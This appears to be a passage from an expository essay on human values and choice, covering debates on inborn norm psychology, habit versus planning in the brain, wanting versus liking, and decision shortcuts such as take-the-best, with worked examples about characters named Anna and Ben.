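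Studies of adoptees give a more direct view of what parents pass on. In *On the Origins of Risk-Taking in Financial Markets* (2017), Sandra Black and colleagues compared Swedish adoptees with their biological and adoptive parents and found that both upbringing and biological background influenced whether the adoptees owned shares. But the adoptive parents may have passed on knowledge of how to buy shares rather than a taste for risk.

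### Is the capacity for norms inborn?

Nearly everyone in this field agrees that people learn the content of their norms. The Semai of Malaysia forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of fighting bravado. A child can grow up to follow either code. Researchers disagree about whether humans also inherit mental mechanisms specifically for learning and following norms.

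Sripada and Stich propose that people have two inborn mechanisms that evolved to handle norms. The first detects signs that a norm exists, works out what it requires and passes this information to the second. The second stores the norm, detects violations, and makes people want both to obey and to punish those who don't. Sripada and Stich argue that this explains why every known society has norms, and why children between three and five can already tell them from other social rules. It would also explain why children get angry at rule-breakers although adults seldom teach them to. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture-gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, give an evolutionary account of such a "norm-psychology". Once groups had norms, people who learned them quickly did better, so genes that helped with this could spread.

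Heyes doubts that humans evolved genetic adaptations specifically for norms. She thinks people inherit powerful general abilities to learn and remember, an interest in faces and voices, and a sensitivity to social rewards, and that these are enough for a small child to follow norms and react to violations. Children later learn to think explicitly about what people ought to do, largely through conversation. She compares this ability to reading, which is important and widespread but too recent for humans to have evolved a special mechanism for it.

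Heyes also replies to the nativists' evidence. All societies face similar problems of cooperation, so they could have invented norms independently. Early development shows that a trait is inborn only if children have had too little opportunity to learn it, but most children hear about rules constantly. The confusion between what is common and what is right is also a problem for nativists, because a mechanism specifically for norms should not so easily lead people to treat a popular kind of music as the right kind. A nativist could answer that for our ancestors it was usually safest to treat common behaviour as compulsory. Heyes considers that a fudge unless someone can say when it was safest and show that people make the mistake in just those conditions.

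House and colleagues called their paper *Universal norm psychology* because children in six very different societies came to respond to norms in similar ways. On Heyes's argument, this similarity doesn't settle whether the response is innate or learned, since all the children had adults around to teach them about norms.

Some of her own evidence is open to a similar objection. She points out that learning what a group prefers and learning which box gives a reward depend on the same dopamine system. *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, a reply to her article, cites research in which the brain processes social and non-social learning separately. But separate processing isn't proof of an inborn mechanism either, because learning to read also produces a specialised area in the brain.

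Some researchers take intermediate positions. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, argues that inborn learning biases and emotional learning mechanisms together let people absorb their culture's values quickly. He also warns against equating "inborn" with "unalterable", since people are born disliking bitter tastes but can come to enjoy them. Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, question whether there is a single norm system and suggest that people may follow norms through different processes in different cases.

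Better evidence would come from children whose opportunities to learn about norms differ. Deaf children whose hearing families sign little, for example, miss much of the talk about what is and isn't allowed. If they learned to distinguish norms from regularities at the usual age, and objected to violations nobody had explained to them, that would favour Sripada and Stich's account. Heyes's account would look much stronger if the children learned this later the more conversation they had missed, and caught up once they had people to sign with.

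## Habit, planning and means that become ends

Anna's values, whether inborn or learned, matter only if they affect what she does, and her brain seems to have more than one way of turning them into action. One Saturday she sets off to buy paint and takes the road to her children's school. She doesn't want to go there, but she has taken that road every weekday for three years.

### Three ways of assigning value

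Neuroscientists often distinguish three ways in which a brain can work out what an action is worth. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, summarises them from a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan:

- Planning, or model-based control, uses a learned model of what leads to what. The person imagines the consequences of each action and judges them by present needs. This comes closest to Yudkowsky's ideal decision system, and it takes a lot of computation.
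- Habit, or model-free control, uses a stored estimate of how well an action has paid off in the past. The estimate is a bare number, with no record of what the reward was.
- Built-in reactions, or Pavlovian control, make animals approach signs of food and withdraw from signs of harm, whatever approaching or withdrawing achieves.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then someone poisons the cheese. If the rat plans, it will stop pressing once it knows about the poison, but if it relies on habit, it will keep pressing because its stored value for pressing the lever hasn't changed. Built-in reactions can be even harder to change than habits. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger arranged for food to move away from animals when they approached it and closer when they backed off, but the animals couldn't help approaching.

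### Why a habit outlives its purpose

A simple rule describes how the stored value changes with experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the stored value of the action, r is the reward it has just brought, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better or worse things went than expected. Each repetition moves V a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward.

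Suppose Anna buys petrol at a supermarket because it is the cheapest in town, and each visit is worth 10 to her. If α is 0.2 and V starts at 0, V rises to 2 after one visit, 3.6 after two and 8.9 after ten. After years of visits it is almost 10. Then the supermarket raises its prices, and a visit is worth nothing to her, while a visit to a garage across the road would be worth 4.

| Visits since the price rise | Stored value of the supermarket |
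|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 |

If Anna went by stored value alone, she would make five bad trips before she preferred the garage, whereas planning would let her switch as soon as she heard about the new prices. The rule changes V only when she goes there, so neither hearing about the prices nor the passage of time affects it. Without planning, she would drive back to the supermarket even after six months abroad. A higher learning rate would end the habit sooner, but it would also make her abandon a good garage after one or two unlucky visits.

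Anna cares about the price of petrol as much as ever, and her habit formed because she does. An economist who saw only those five trips might conclude that she doesn't care about it.

### Looking for habits in rats and people

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the devaluation test, the standard way to tell habit from planning. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats return to the lever, it no longer delivers pellets, so they can't learn from pressing it that the food has become unpleasant. After moderate training, rats press less than they would for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing, which researchers take as the mark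 of a habit.

The same change has been surprisingly hard to show in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce this kind of effect in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. In one of these, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to press needlessly than those who had practised twice.

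Two other teams also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after either amount of training. The teams suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, doubted this. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat the snacks, so they may have been saving them for later, trying to do well in the experiment, or passing the time. The researchers therefore used money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and extra training did not make them more habitual. The others tended to rate the devalued reward higher, and some had apparently misunderstood the instructions. Data from the two earlier teams showed a similar link between weak devaluation and persistent pressing.

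The researchers saw people working for something they supposedly didn't want, and called it a habit. An equally good explanation is that the people did want it. This is a small-scale version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

People do have habits, as Anna's wrong turning shows, but planning may override them when there is time. Robert Hardwick and colleagues trained people to give particular responses to particular signals, then changed the correct responses. People lapsed into the old responses when they had very little time to prepare, and did so more after long training. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training, then tested both under time pressure. One group had to hold back responses that earned something no longer worth having, and the other had to switch to new responses. The two tests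 gave different results, so failing to stop and failing to switch may not measure the same thing. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that a third kind of test, in which responding now prevents the reward, failed to detect habit formation.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which planning and habit lead to different choices on the next turn, so they could tell the two apart without spoiling a reward. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. In every round they first chose between two symbols. One led to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and a pink screen otherwise, and the other did the reverse (the colours here are only labels). On the second screen they chose again and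 either won money or didn't. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

The informative rounds are those in which a symbol leads to the screen it usually doesn't. Say a player picks the "blue" symbol, lands on pink by chance, and wins. A habit learner will pick the same symbol again because it led to a win, but a planner will switch to the other symbol, which is more likely to lead back to pink.

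| Last round | Habit learner's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | Same symbol | Same symbol |
| Unusual screen, won | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Usual screen, lost | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Unusual screen, lost | Other symbol | Same symbol |

People used both strategies. A model that mixed them fitted their choices best, with a median weight of 61 per cent on habit and 39 per cent on planning. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains and found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, reflected both strategies. They had expected these signals to reflect habit learning alone. The signals also reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices did, which makes the idea of a separate habit system harder to defend.

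The behavioural result has come into question too. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that when they explained the task more fully, people planned nearly all the time. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* the researchers recall that they had set out to study habits. Neither planning nor habit could explain how their first participants behaved, so the researchers rewrote the instructions as a story with causes and effects, and the signs of habit disappeared. They also showed by simulation that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to mix planning with habit. But a larger group later given the same instructions showed a mixture again, so confusion may not be the whole explanation.

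The opposite error is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that small changes to the task can make a pure habit learner look like a planner. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original version also gave people little reason to plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report that people plan more or less depending on what the situation demands. Given these problems, the figure of 61 per cent, which describes 17 people in one game, is weak evidence of how much people rely on habit in ordinary life.

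### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect measure of what drives choice would not show whether people enjoy what they get. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which is close to appetite or craving, from liking, the pleasure of having the thing. The two depend on partly separate processes in the brain, though people tend to treat them as one.

Berridge measured how much rats liked a taste by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. He and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, which showed that they still liked it even though they no longer wanted it. Mice with unusually high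 dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson think addiction is similar, in that craving can grow while enjoyment stays the same or shrinks. Facial expressions are an indirect measure, since nobody knows what a rat feels when it licks its lips.

Animals can also start to want something before they have ever liked it. Mike Robinson and Berridge repeatedly showed rats a small metal stick and then squirted intensely salty water into their mouths. The rats came to dread the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The researchers then gave them injections that produce a severe craving for salt. The next time the stick appeared, the rats rushed over and gnawed at it, although they had never tasted the water while craving salt. The habit rule can't explain this, because every past experience with the stick had been bad.

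Revealed preferences mostly reflect wanting. If Anna stays up past midnight looking at car advertisements without enjoying it, her behaviour still suggests that the advertisements have high utility for her. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want, though he calls his emphasis on liking a preliminary conjecture.

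### The hidden utility function

Muehlhauser saw an opportunity in the conflict between the three systems. People break the axioms of expected utility, he suggested, perhaps because planning, habit and built-in reactions value the same options differently and all contribute to the choice. On reflection, a person might disown the outputs of habit and built-in reactions as cheap approximations. What remained would be the planning system's values, which might look much more like a utility function. (He hoped that an artificial intelligence could one day use such a function to work out what people want.)

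The idea fits the example of Anna's petrol. When she plans, she wants cheap fuel, but she goes to the supermarket out of habit, and if someone pointed this out she would side with the plan. The idea also explains how a person with consistent values could behave inconsistently. As Dayan notes, the three systems could share a single utility function for outcomes and still favour different actions.

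But the planning system may not be consistent, as Muehlhauser acknowledges. The Allais choices give a reason to doubt that it is, because people still make them when comparing numbered tickets on paper, with no habit to follow and as much time as they like. Someone defending the system's consistency could say that the word "certain" triggers a built-in attraction to safe things, but would then need evidence of that reaction apart from the inconsistency it is supposed to explain.

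Yudkowsky worried instead that someone might discard the other two systems and then discover that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" If Byrnes is right about social instincts, this is a serious risk, because affection begins with inborn reactions and a planner's goals have to come from somewhere. Muehlhauser could answer that Anna's love for her children has long been part of her plans, wherever it began. But then she would be keeping her love and dropping her petrol habit because she endorses only the love, and it would hardly matter which system each came from.

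In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes rejects the division itself. He argues that researchers use "model-based" for two unrelated things: an inborn circuit that makes salt attractive to an animal short of salt, and a learned understanding of the world. He also thinks that habits and plans are much the same kind of thing. The thought of biting one's nails and the thought of walking to the shop for sweets both come from the learned model, and the same predictor estimates how good each one is. With enough repetition, the walk becomes attractive without any thought of the sweets.

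One of Byrnes's examples is a story told by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily and was sick that night from too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and walked across town to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had planned the walk, but his plan relied on an outdated estimate of how much he would like the fruit. Similarly, rats that learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but didn't open the flap to get the food. Byrnes suggests that bodily reactions such as disgust respond mainly to what is about to happen, while a more general estimate of value covers events further ahead. He admits that such experiments usually have several possible explanations. But if plans depend on stored values in this way, subtracting the effects of habit from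 a person's behaviour won't leave a pure utility function.

Sotala objects that a single utility function describes inner conflict badly even when it predicts behaviour. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In a task called Less Is More, children point to one of two trays, knowing that they will get the treats on the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive two. A utility function fitted to their pointing would imply that they prefer two treats to five, which is presumably false. One can add a term for "pointing at the bigger pile", but the function then treats that urge as a taste and leaves out that the children would gladly be rid of it.

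### Whether the brain computes values at all

All these accounts assume that the brain attaches some sort of value to options. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question whether it usually does. By value they mean a number on a single scale for everything, on which the brain could compare an apple with an hour's rest. They accept that people can work out such values when they have to. But someone choosing between an orange and a car only needs to know whether they are thirsty or have somewhere to go. With more similar options, people can compare one feature at a time or use some other shortcut.

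The main evidence on the other side comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, where many neurons fire more for options that an animal prefers. The same region in humans tracks the rate at which people trade money for the chance to see attractive faces, according to research described in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. Hayden and Niv raise several problems with reading such activity as value:

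- In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A true common scale would give the reward the same value both times. The neurons may have been registering the result of a comparison rather than supplying the numbers for it.
- Anything that affects choice, such as attention or readiness to move, will correlate with value, because researchers infer value from choice in the first place.
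- Some neurons in the area fire less for better options, and most show no relation to value. With only three or four rewards in an experiment, cells that merely identify the rewards could look as if they were ranking them.

They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce about the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml. When they wrote the paper, they knew of nobody who had tried this.

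Their alternative is that brains learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner of this kind may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always picks a best action, but it has lost the information that the fourth is just as good and that the second beats the first. An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people can learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the option that won less often and the one that lost less often, they tended to choose the one that lost less often. They had apparently learned which option to choose and which to avoid in each pair, without a common scale on which winning beats losing.

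Correlation can't settle the matter, so researchers have tried interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) makes the strongest case for value signals, reporting that electrical stimulation changed what animals chose. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose normally with part of the area switched off, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of such studies as conflicting. Other regions may be able to take over when the area is switched off, or the signals may serve learning more than choosing. The stimulation results are strong evidence that these neurons have some role in choice, but they don't show that the neurons represent the value of everything on a single scale.

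### How means become ends

Habit learning also suggests how Anna could come to want something for itself that she once wanted for its effects. John Stuart Mill discussed such changes in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake, so he had to explain why they also desire money and virtue that way. He wrote that money is originally worth only what it will buy, but people associate it with so many pleasures that they come to desire it for itself, and may want to have it more than they want to spend it. He thought virtue also starts as a means to pleasure and protection from pain. Mill concluded that such things become part of a person's happiness. This saves his theory, but if anything a person wants for its own sake counts as part of their happiness, no desire could be evidence against it.

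In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. He called this functional autonomy. For example, a former sailor may miss the sea even though he first went there to earn a living, and a craftsman may take care over work that nobody will inspect.

A fuller version of the habit rule, which *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* sets out, shows how this could begin. For an action with several steps, the prediction error is

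δ = r + V(next step) − V(this step)

so a step can gain value simply by leading to another step that already has some. Value spreads backwards from the meal to the shop, from the shop to the money, and from the money to the job. Sotala gives a similar account to Byrnes's, in which human values are concepts that cover many situations where a person was rewarded.

However, the rule explains less than Allport claimed. If money stopped buying anything, V(next step) would fall, and the value of money would then fall too. A motive that lasts for decades must therefore have another source of reward. The craftsman may take pride in his work or enjoy using his skill, in which case his motive still depends on reward, but a different one. Allport's examples are compatible with this reading and with the reading that the motive has become independent of reward.

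Experiments show that people can quickly start to pursue a means for its own sake. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee and colleagues offered people a short task that earned vanilla ice cream or a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. Most preferred vanilla and chose the short task. Others were offered 60 points for the short task or 100 for the long one, and could trade 60 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. The points had no other use, but many more people now chose the long task. In a later experiment by Hsee's group, people could listen to pleasant music or put up with unpleasant noise to earn chocolates, which they had to eat on the spot. Those who could easily earn chocolates earned far more than they ate.

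The participants in these experiments probably didn't come to value points for their own sake within a few minutes. They probably took a higher number as a sign of a better deal, as it usually is, and didn't check. An observer would find it hard to tell them from Mill's miser, since both give up something they enjoy for tokens they won't use.

### A test for terminal values

The obvious way to tell terminal (or intrinsic) values from instrumental ones is to ask the person. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, recommends imagining that a thing has no further effects and asking whether one would still want it. Most people would not want money under that condition, just as few would want a pile of banknotes that hyperinflation had made useless. Pleasure does pass this test, since it would be odd to ask someone what they got out of a wonderful experience besides the experience.

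Greenberg, who founds software companies, thinks the exercise can keep people out of what he calls value traps. His example is someone who goes into finance because they associate money with autonomy, works punishing hours for thirty years, and then realises that they gave up their autonomy. He also surveyed people about 60 possible intrinsic values. In his American sample, 74 per cent counted their own happiness as an intrinsic value, 60 per cent counted humans being kind to each other, and 49 per cent counted people suffering less. He advises treating the figures with great caution, because such values are very hard to measure.

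The test can go wrong in several ways. It is difficult to imagine something without any of its effects. A person may think they would want a heap of gold coins they could never spend, while assuming without noticing that they could melt it down for a statue of themselves. People also mistake pleasant feelings for values. Someone may love watching kittens play with yarn and still have no wish to fill the universe with them. Answers can change with further thought, or with something as minor as what the person had for breakfast. People also sometimes give a respectable purpose for something they want for its own sake, as when they say they have fun to avoid burning out.

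Some things can't be separated from their effects, even in imagination. Anna wants her children to be safe, and safety consists largely in certain things not happening to them later. If she tries to imagine safety without its effects, there is little left to want, though it seems wrong to call her concern merely instrumental.

Stored values cause the most trouble. The rat presses its lever after the cheese has gone bad because the value stored for pressing doesn't depend on any thought of cheese. Anna can likewise suppose that leaving the lights on costs nothing and harms nobody, and still feel uneasy. Avoiding waste might be a terminal value for her, or her unease might be left over from living with her parents, who told her off for leaving the lights on. She can't easily tell which by imagining, but she might by experience. If she spent a year somewhere with free and plentiful electricity,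 and regularly left the lights on without any bad result, a leftover habit should weaken a little each time, as the supermarket's value did.

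## Decision shortcuts that replace full weighing

Habits help only with choices a person has made before. Anna's brother Ben is moving to a new city and must choose between two flats he has seen once. He cares about rent, size and commute, with utility weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He could use full weighing, as the car magazine's readers did, by multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that such procedures did not fit what psychologists knew about human thinking, and researchers have since described many shortcuts that people might use instead.

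### Four ways to choose a flat

Higher scores are better, so flat B is the cheaper one.

| | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Size | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Commute | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Full weighing | | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Equal weighting | | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Counting wins | | 2 | 1 |

Equal weighting means adding up the raw scores without the weights. Counting wins means choosing the flat that is better on more attributes, regardless of the weights or how far apart the scores are. Both lead Ben to flat A, as full weighing does. Take-the-best means choosing the option that does better on the most important attribute. For Ben that is rent, so he would take flat B. He would consider size only if the rents were equal.

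Suppose Ben uses take-the-best and rents flat B. An economist who assumes that he weighed everything will conclude that rent has more than two-thirds of the total weight, because otherwise he would not have preferred B to flat A. Now suppose Ben also prefers a flat that scores 0.61 on rent and 0.1 on each of the other two attributes to one that scores 0.60 on rent and 0.9 on each of the others, because the first is slightly cheaper. Full weighing can explain that choice only if the weight on rent is above 0.98. After a few more choices like these, the economist will report that Ben cares only about rent, although half of his weight is on other things.

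The economist is wrong about how Ben turns wants into actions, and more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Pairs of flats with equal rents would help a little, because Ben would take the larger one, while someone who cared only about rent would have no preference. But Ben would also take the larger one if he weighed everything and gave size and commute tiny weights. To tell a shortcut from full weighing, researchers have to study how a person reaches a decision as well as what they choose.

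On the layered account, shortcuts serve a person's underlying weights, so we need to explain in what sense Ben's weight on rent is 0.5 if he never uses that number. A natural answer is that his underlying weights are the ones he would use if he had the time and patience. His shortcut then serves them well if it usually leads him to the flat that full weighing would have picked.

### How much a shortcut loses

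In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used computer simulation to apply ten decision rules to thousands of random choices between two, five or eight options, each with two, five or eight attributes. They scored each rule by the value of the options it selected, judged by the full set of weights, with random choice set at 0 and full weighing at 1. They also counted the steps each rule took, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers or multiplying them.

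The table includes one more shortcut, elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. The chooser considers one attribute at a time, starting with the most important, and rejects every option that falls below a minimum on it, until one option is left.

| | Steps | Similar weights | Very unequal weights | Very unequal weights, at most 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
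| Equal weighting | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Take-the-best | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Counting wins | 148 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

When one attribute matters far more than the rest, take-the-best achieves 90 per cent of the possible gain with less than 40 per cent of the steps that full weighing takes. When the attributes matter about equally, equal weighting does nearly as well with about half the steps. Counting wins takes almost as many steps as full weighing, so it is a poor shortcut. When the number of steps is tightly limited, full weighing does badly because it runs out after examining a few options thoroughly and the others not at all.

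These figures probably overstate how well some of the shortcuts work. The random choices included options that were worse than another in every respect. When Payne and colleagues removed those options, equal weighting fell to 0.41 with similar weights and 0.27 with unequal ones, and counting wins did barely better than chance. Take-the-best hardly changed. Real shortlists often resemble this harder version. Ben, for example, will already have crossed off any flat that is more expensive, smaller and further away than another.

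### When people switch

Since no shortcut does well in every situation, people can choose according to their weights with little effort only if they switch shortcuts as the situation changes. Payne and colleagues gave 16 students 40 choices each, with four gambles in every choice. The gambles in each choice had the same four probabilities, which therefore acted as weights on the payoffs. Boxes on a screen hid the numbers, and students had to move the mouse over a box to see its number. The computer recorded which boxes they opened, in what order and for how long.

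When one outcome was much more likely than the others, the students moved more often from gamble to gamble within a single outcome, as take-the-best requires, and less often through one gamble at a time. On a scale from 1 (entirely by gamble) to −1 (entirely by outcome), the average fell from −0.12 to −0.37. Payne and colleagues took this as a sign that the students cared about accuracy as well as saving effort, because in the simulation each rule took the same number of steps however similar the weights were.

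Time pressure had a weaker effect on strategy. With a limit of 15 seconds, the average on the same scale moved only from −0.22 to −0.28, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students mainly coped by opening half as many boxes and reading each one faster. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also read faster but showed no sign of changing strategy. The researchers suggested that people first speed up, then become more selective, and change strategy only if that isn't enough. This is plausible but based on comparing two small groups.

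With practice, the students' scores on timed choices rose from 0.33 in the first half of the session to 0.63 in the second. Their scores on untimed choices barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.61. But scores were based on each gamble's average payoff, so a student who disliked risk could lose points for following their own preferences.

Pachur (2022) describes a similar pattern in later research, with people relying more on shortcuts like take-the-best when they are short of time or doing a second task. Such shortcuts suit choices where one attribute matters much more than the rest, while equal weighting suits those where the attributes matter about equally or nobody knows which matters most. But people do not always adapt well. In *When time is money*, people for whom delay was costly earned less when the goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort. They had to balance two demands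 that called for different strategies, and those aiming for accuracy may have taken too long.

### When ignoring information helps

Payne and colleagues scored every rule by comparing it with full weighing with no limit on steps, so a shortcut could beat full weighing only when steps were limited. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study questions with a right answer, such as which of two German cities has more people. A person may know a few cues, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league. The take-the-best shortcut starts with the cue that has the highest validity, which means it is right most often when it distinguishes between the two cities. It moves to the next cue only if the first doesn't distinguish between them.

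*Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports how well several methods did on 20 data sets about different topics. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest. Multiple regression, a statistical form of full weighing, finds the weights that best fit the known cases.

| | Cues used, on average | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
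| Equal weighting | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the cases it had learned from and worst on new ones. In a small data set, some cues look important by coincidence, and regression builds those coincidences into its weights, a problem called overfitting. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) concluded that shortcuts would sometimes give more accurate answers even if gathering information and thinking took no effort. Early research they describe found that equal weighting does well against regression when even the best weights predict only moderately well, there are no more than ten cases per cue, and the cues overlap.

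The advantage of shortcuts over full weighing is small, and it disappears in a larger comparison. *Learning From Small Samples*, by Şimşek and Buckmann, compared methods on 63 data sets, training each method on half the objects. A form of regression was right 74.7 per cent of the time, take-the-best 74.3 per cent, the single best cue 73.4 per cent and counting wins 72.5 per cent. With only a handful of examples, the most accurate method was generally counting wins. So the evidence that shortcuts predict about as well as full weighing is much stronger than the evidence that they predict better.

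Take-the-best does well partly because it often gives the same answer as full weighing. If every cue is a yes or a no and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two methods always agree, because the first cue outweighs the other two together and the second outweighs the third. They disagree about Ben's flats because his scores vary by degree, and flat A's large leads in size and commute outweigh flat B's small lead in rent.

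Simple rules are also quick to learn. Suppose a cue points the right way 70 per cent of the time, but a person doesn't yet know which way it points. After one example they will have the direction right with a probability of 0.7, so their chance of getting the next case right is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Şimşek and Buckmann showed that a single example always gives at least 83 per cent of the accuracy a cue could provide. This figure overstates how much the example helps, because a coin toss would already be right half the time.

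The overfitting argument doesn't apply directly to Ben's choice. Regression has to estimate its weights from limited data, whereas Ben's weights are how much he cares about each thing, so no shortcut can reflect his preferences better than using those weights. But he may not know how much a long commute will bother him. In that case he is predicting his future satisfaction from very little experience, and equal weights might do as well as carefully chosen ones.

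### The best use of limited effort

The resource-rational view treats thinking as something a person spends. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths, in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, describe a decision as a series of computations, each with a cost. At every point Ben can either do one more, such as checking the commute from flat B, or stop and choose. The best procedure is the one with the highest

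expected value of the choice − total cost of the computations

A shortcut is resource-rational if it is the best procedure in this sense. The figures from Payne and colleagues give a rough illustration, if every step costs the same and 1 stands for the whole gain from replacing random choice with full weighing:

| Weights | Cost per step | Full weighing | Equal weighting | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
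| Similar | 0.0005 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Similar | 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Very unequal | 0.0005 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Very unequal | 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

If thinking takes little effort, Ben should weigh everything. If it takes four times as much effort, he should use equal weighting when his weights are similar and take-the-best when they are very unequal. The students who changed how they searched shifted in the direction this predicts.

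An obvious objection is that nobody can observe the penalty for each step of thinking. If it is 0.02, all three procedures have negative net value, and Ben should pick a flat at random. A researcher who can set the penalty after seeing the choice can therefore call almost any behaviour optimal, much as one can make any choice consistent by redescribing its outcomes. Todd and Gigerenzer similarly point out that different assumptions about a person's situation and goals lead to different optimal strategies. They also prefer shortcuts with simple stopping rules, because calculating the best moment to stop thinking would itself take a lot of thought. A defender can answer that people don't need to calculate this if they learn from experience which shortcuts work well. The students' improvement with practice fits this answer, and Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people's strategies change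 over time.

The view becomes testable when one set of assumptions about the effort of deciding has to explain behaviour in many situations. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) used a computer to work out the best strategy for a wide range of choices between gambles, then compared the results with what people did. An earlier account with the same title reports more than 2,300 participants. Take-the-best and full weighing were each the best strategy in some situations, and the computer also found good shortcuts that nobody had described. People generally changed strategy to suit the situation, but they tended to collect too little information.

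So the view can fail a test, which partly answers the objection. Its defenders could still explain this failure by supposing that people find looking things up more tiresome than they do in the model. But *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024) also reports that people did not always take full advantage of the way a set of gambles was structured. That finding would be harder to explain in the same way, because the more effort thinking takes, the more reason people have to use a helpful structure.

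### Whole options or single attributes

Full weighing, as economists usually describe it, works option by option. Ben gives each flat a total and then compares the totals. He could instead compare the rents, then the sizes, then the commutes, and add up the weighted differences:

0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.16

This equals the gap between 0.73 and 0.57, so the order of the calculation doesn't matter as long as he includes every attribute and counts each difference in proportion to its size. But comparing one attribute at a time makes it easy to take a shortcut. If he stops after the rent, he has used take-the-best, and if he only notes which flat is better on each attribute, he has counted wins.

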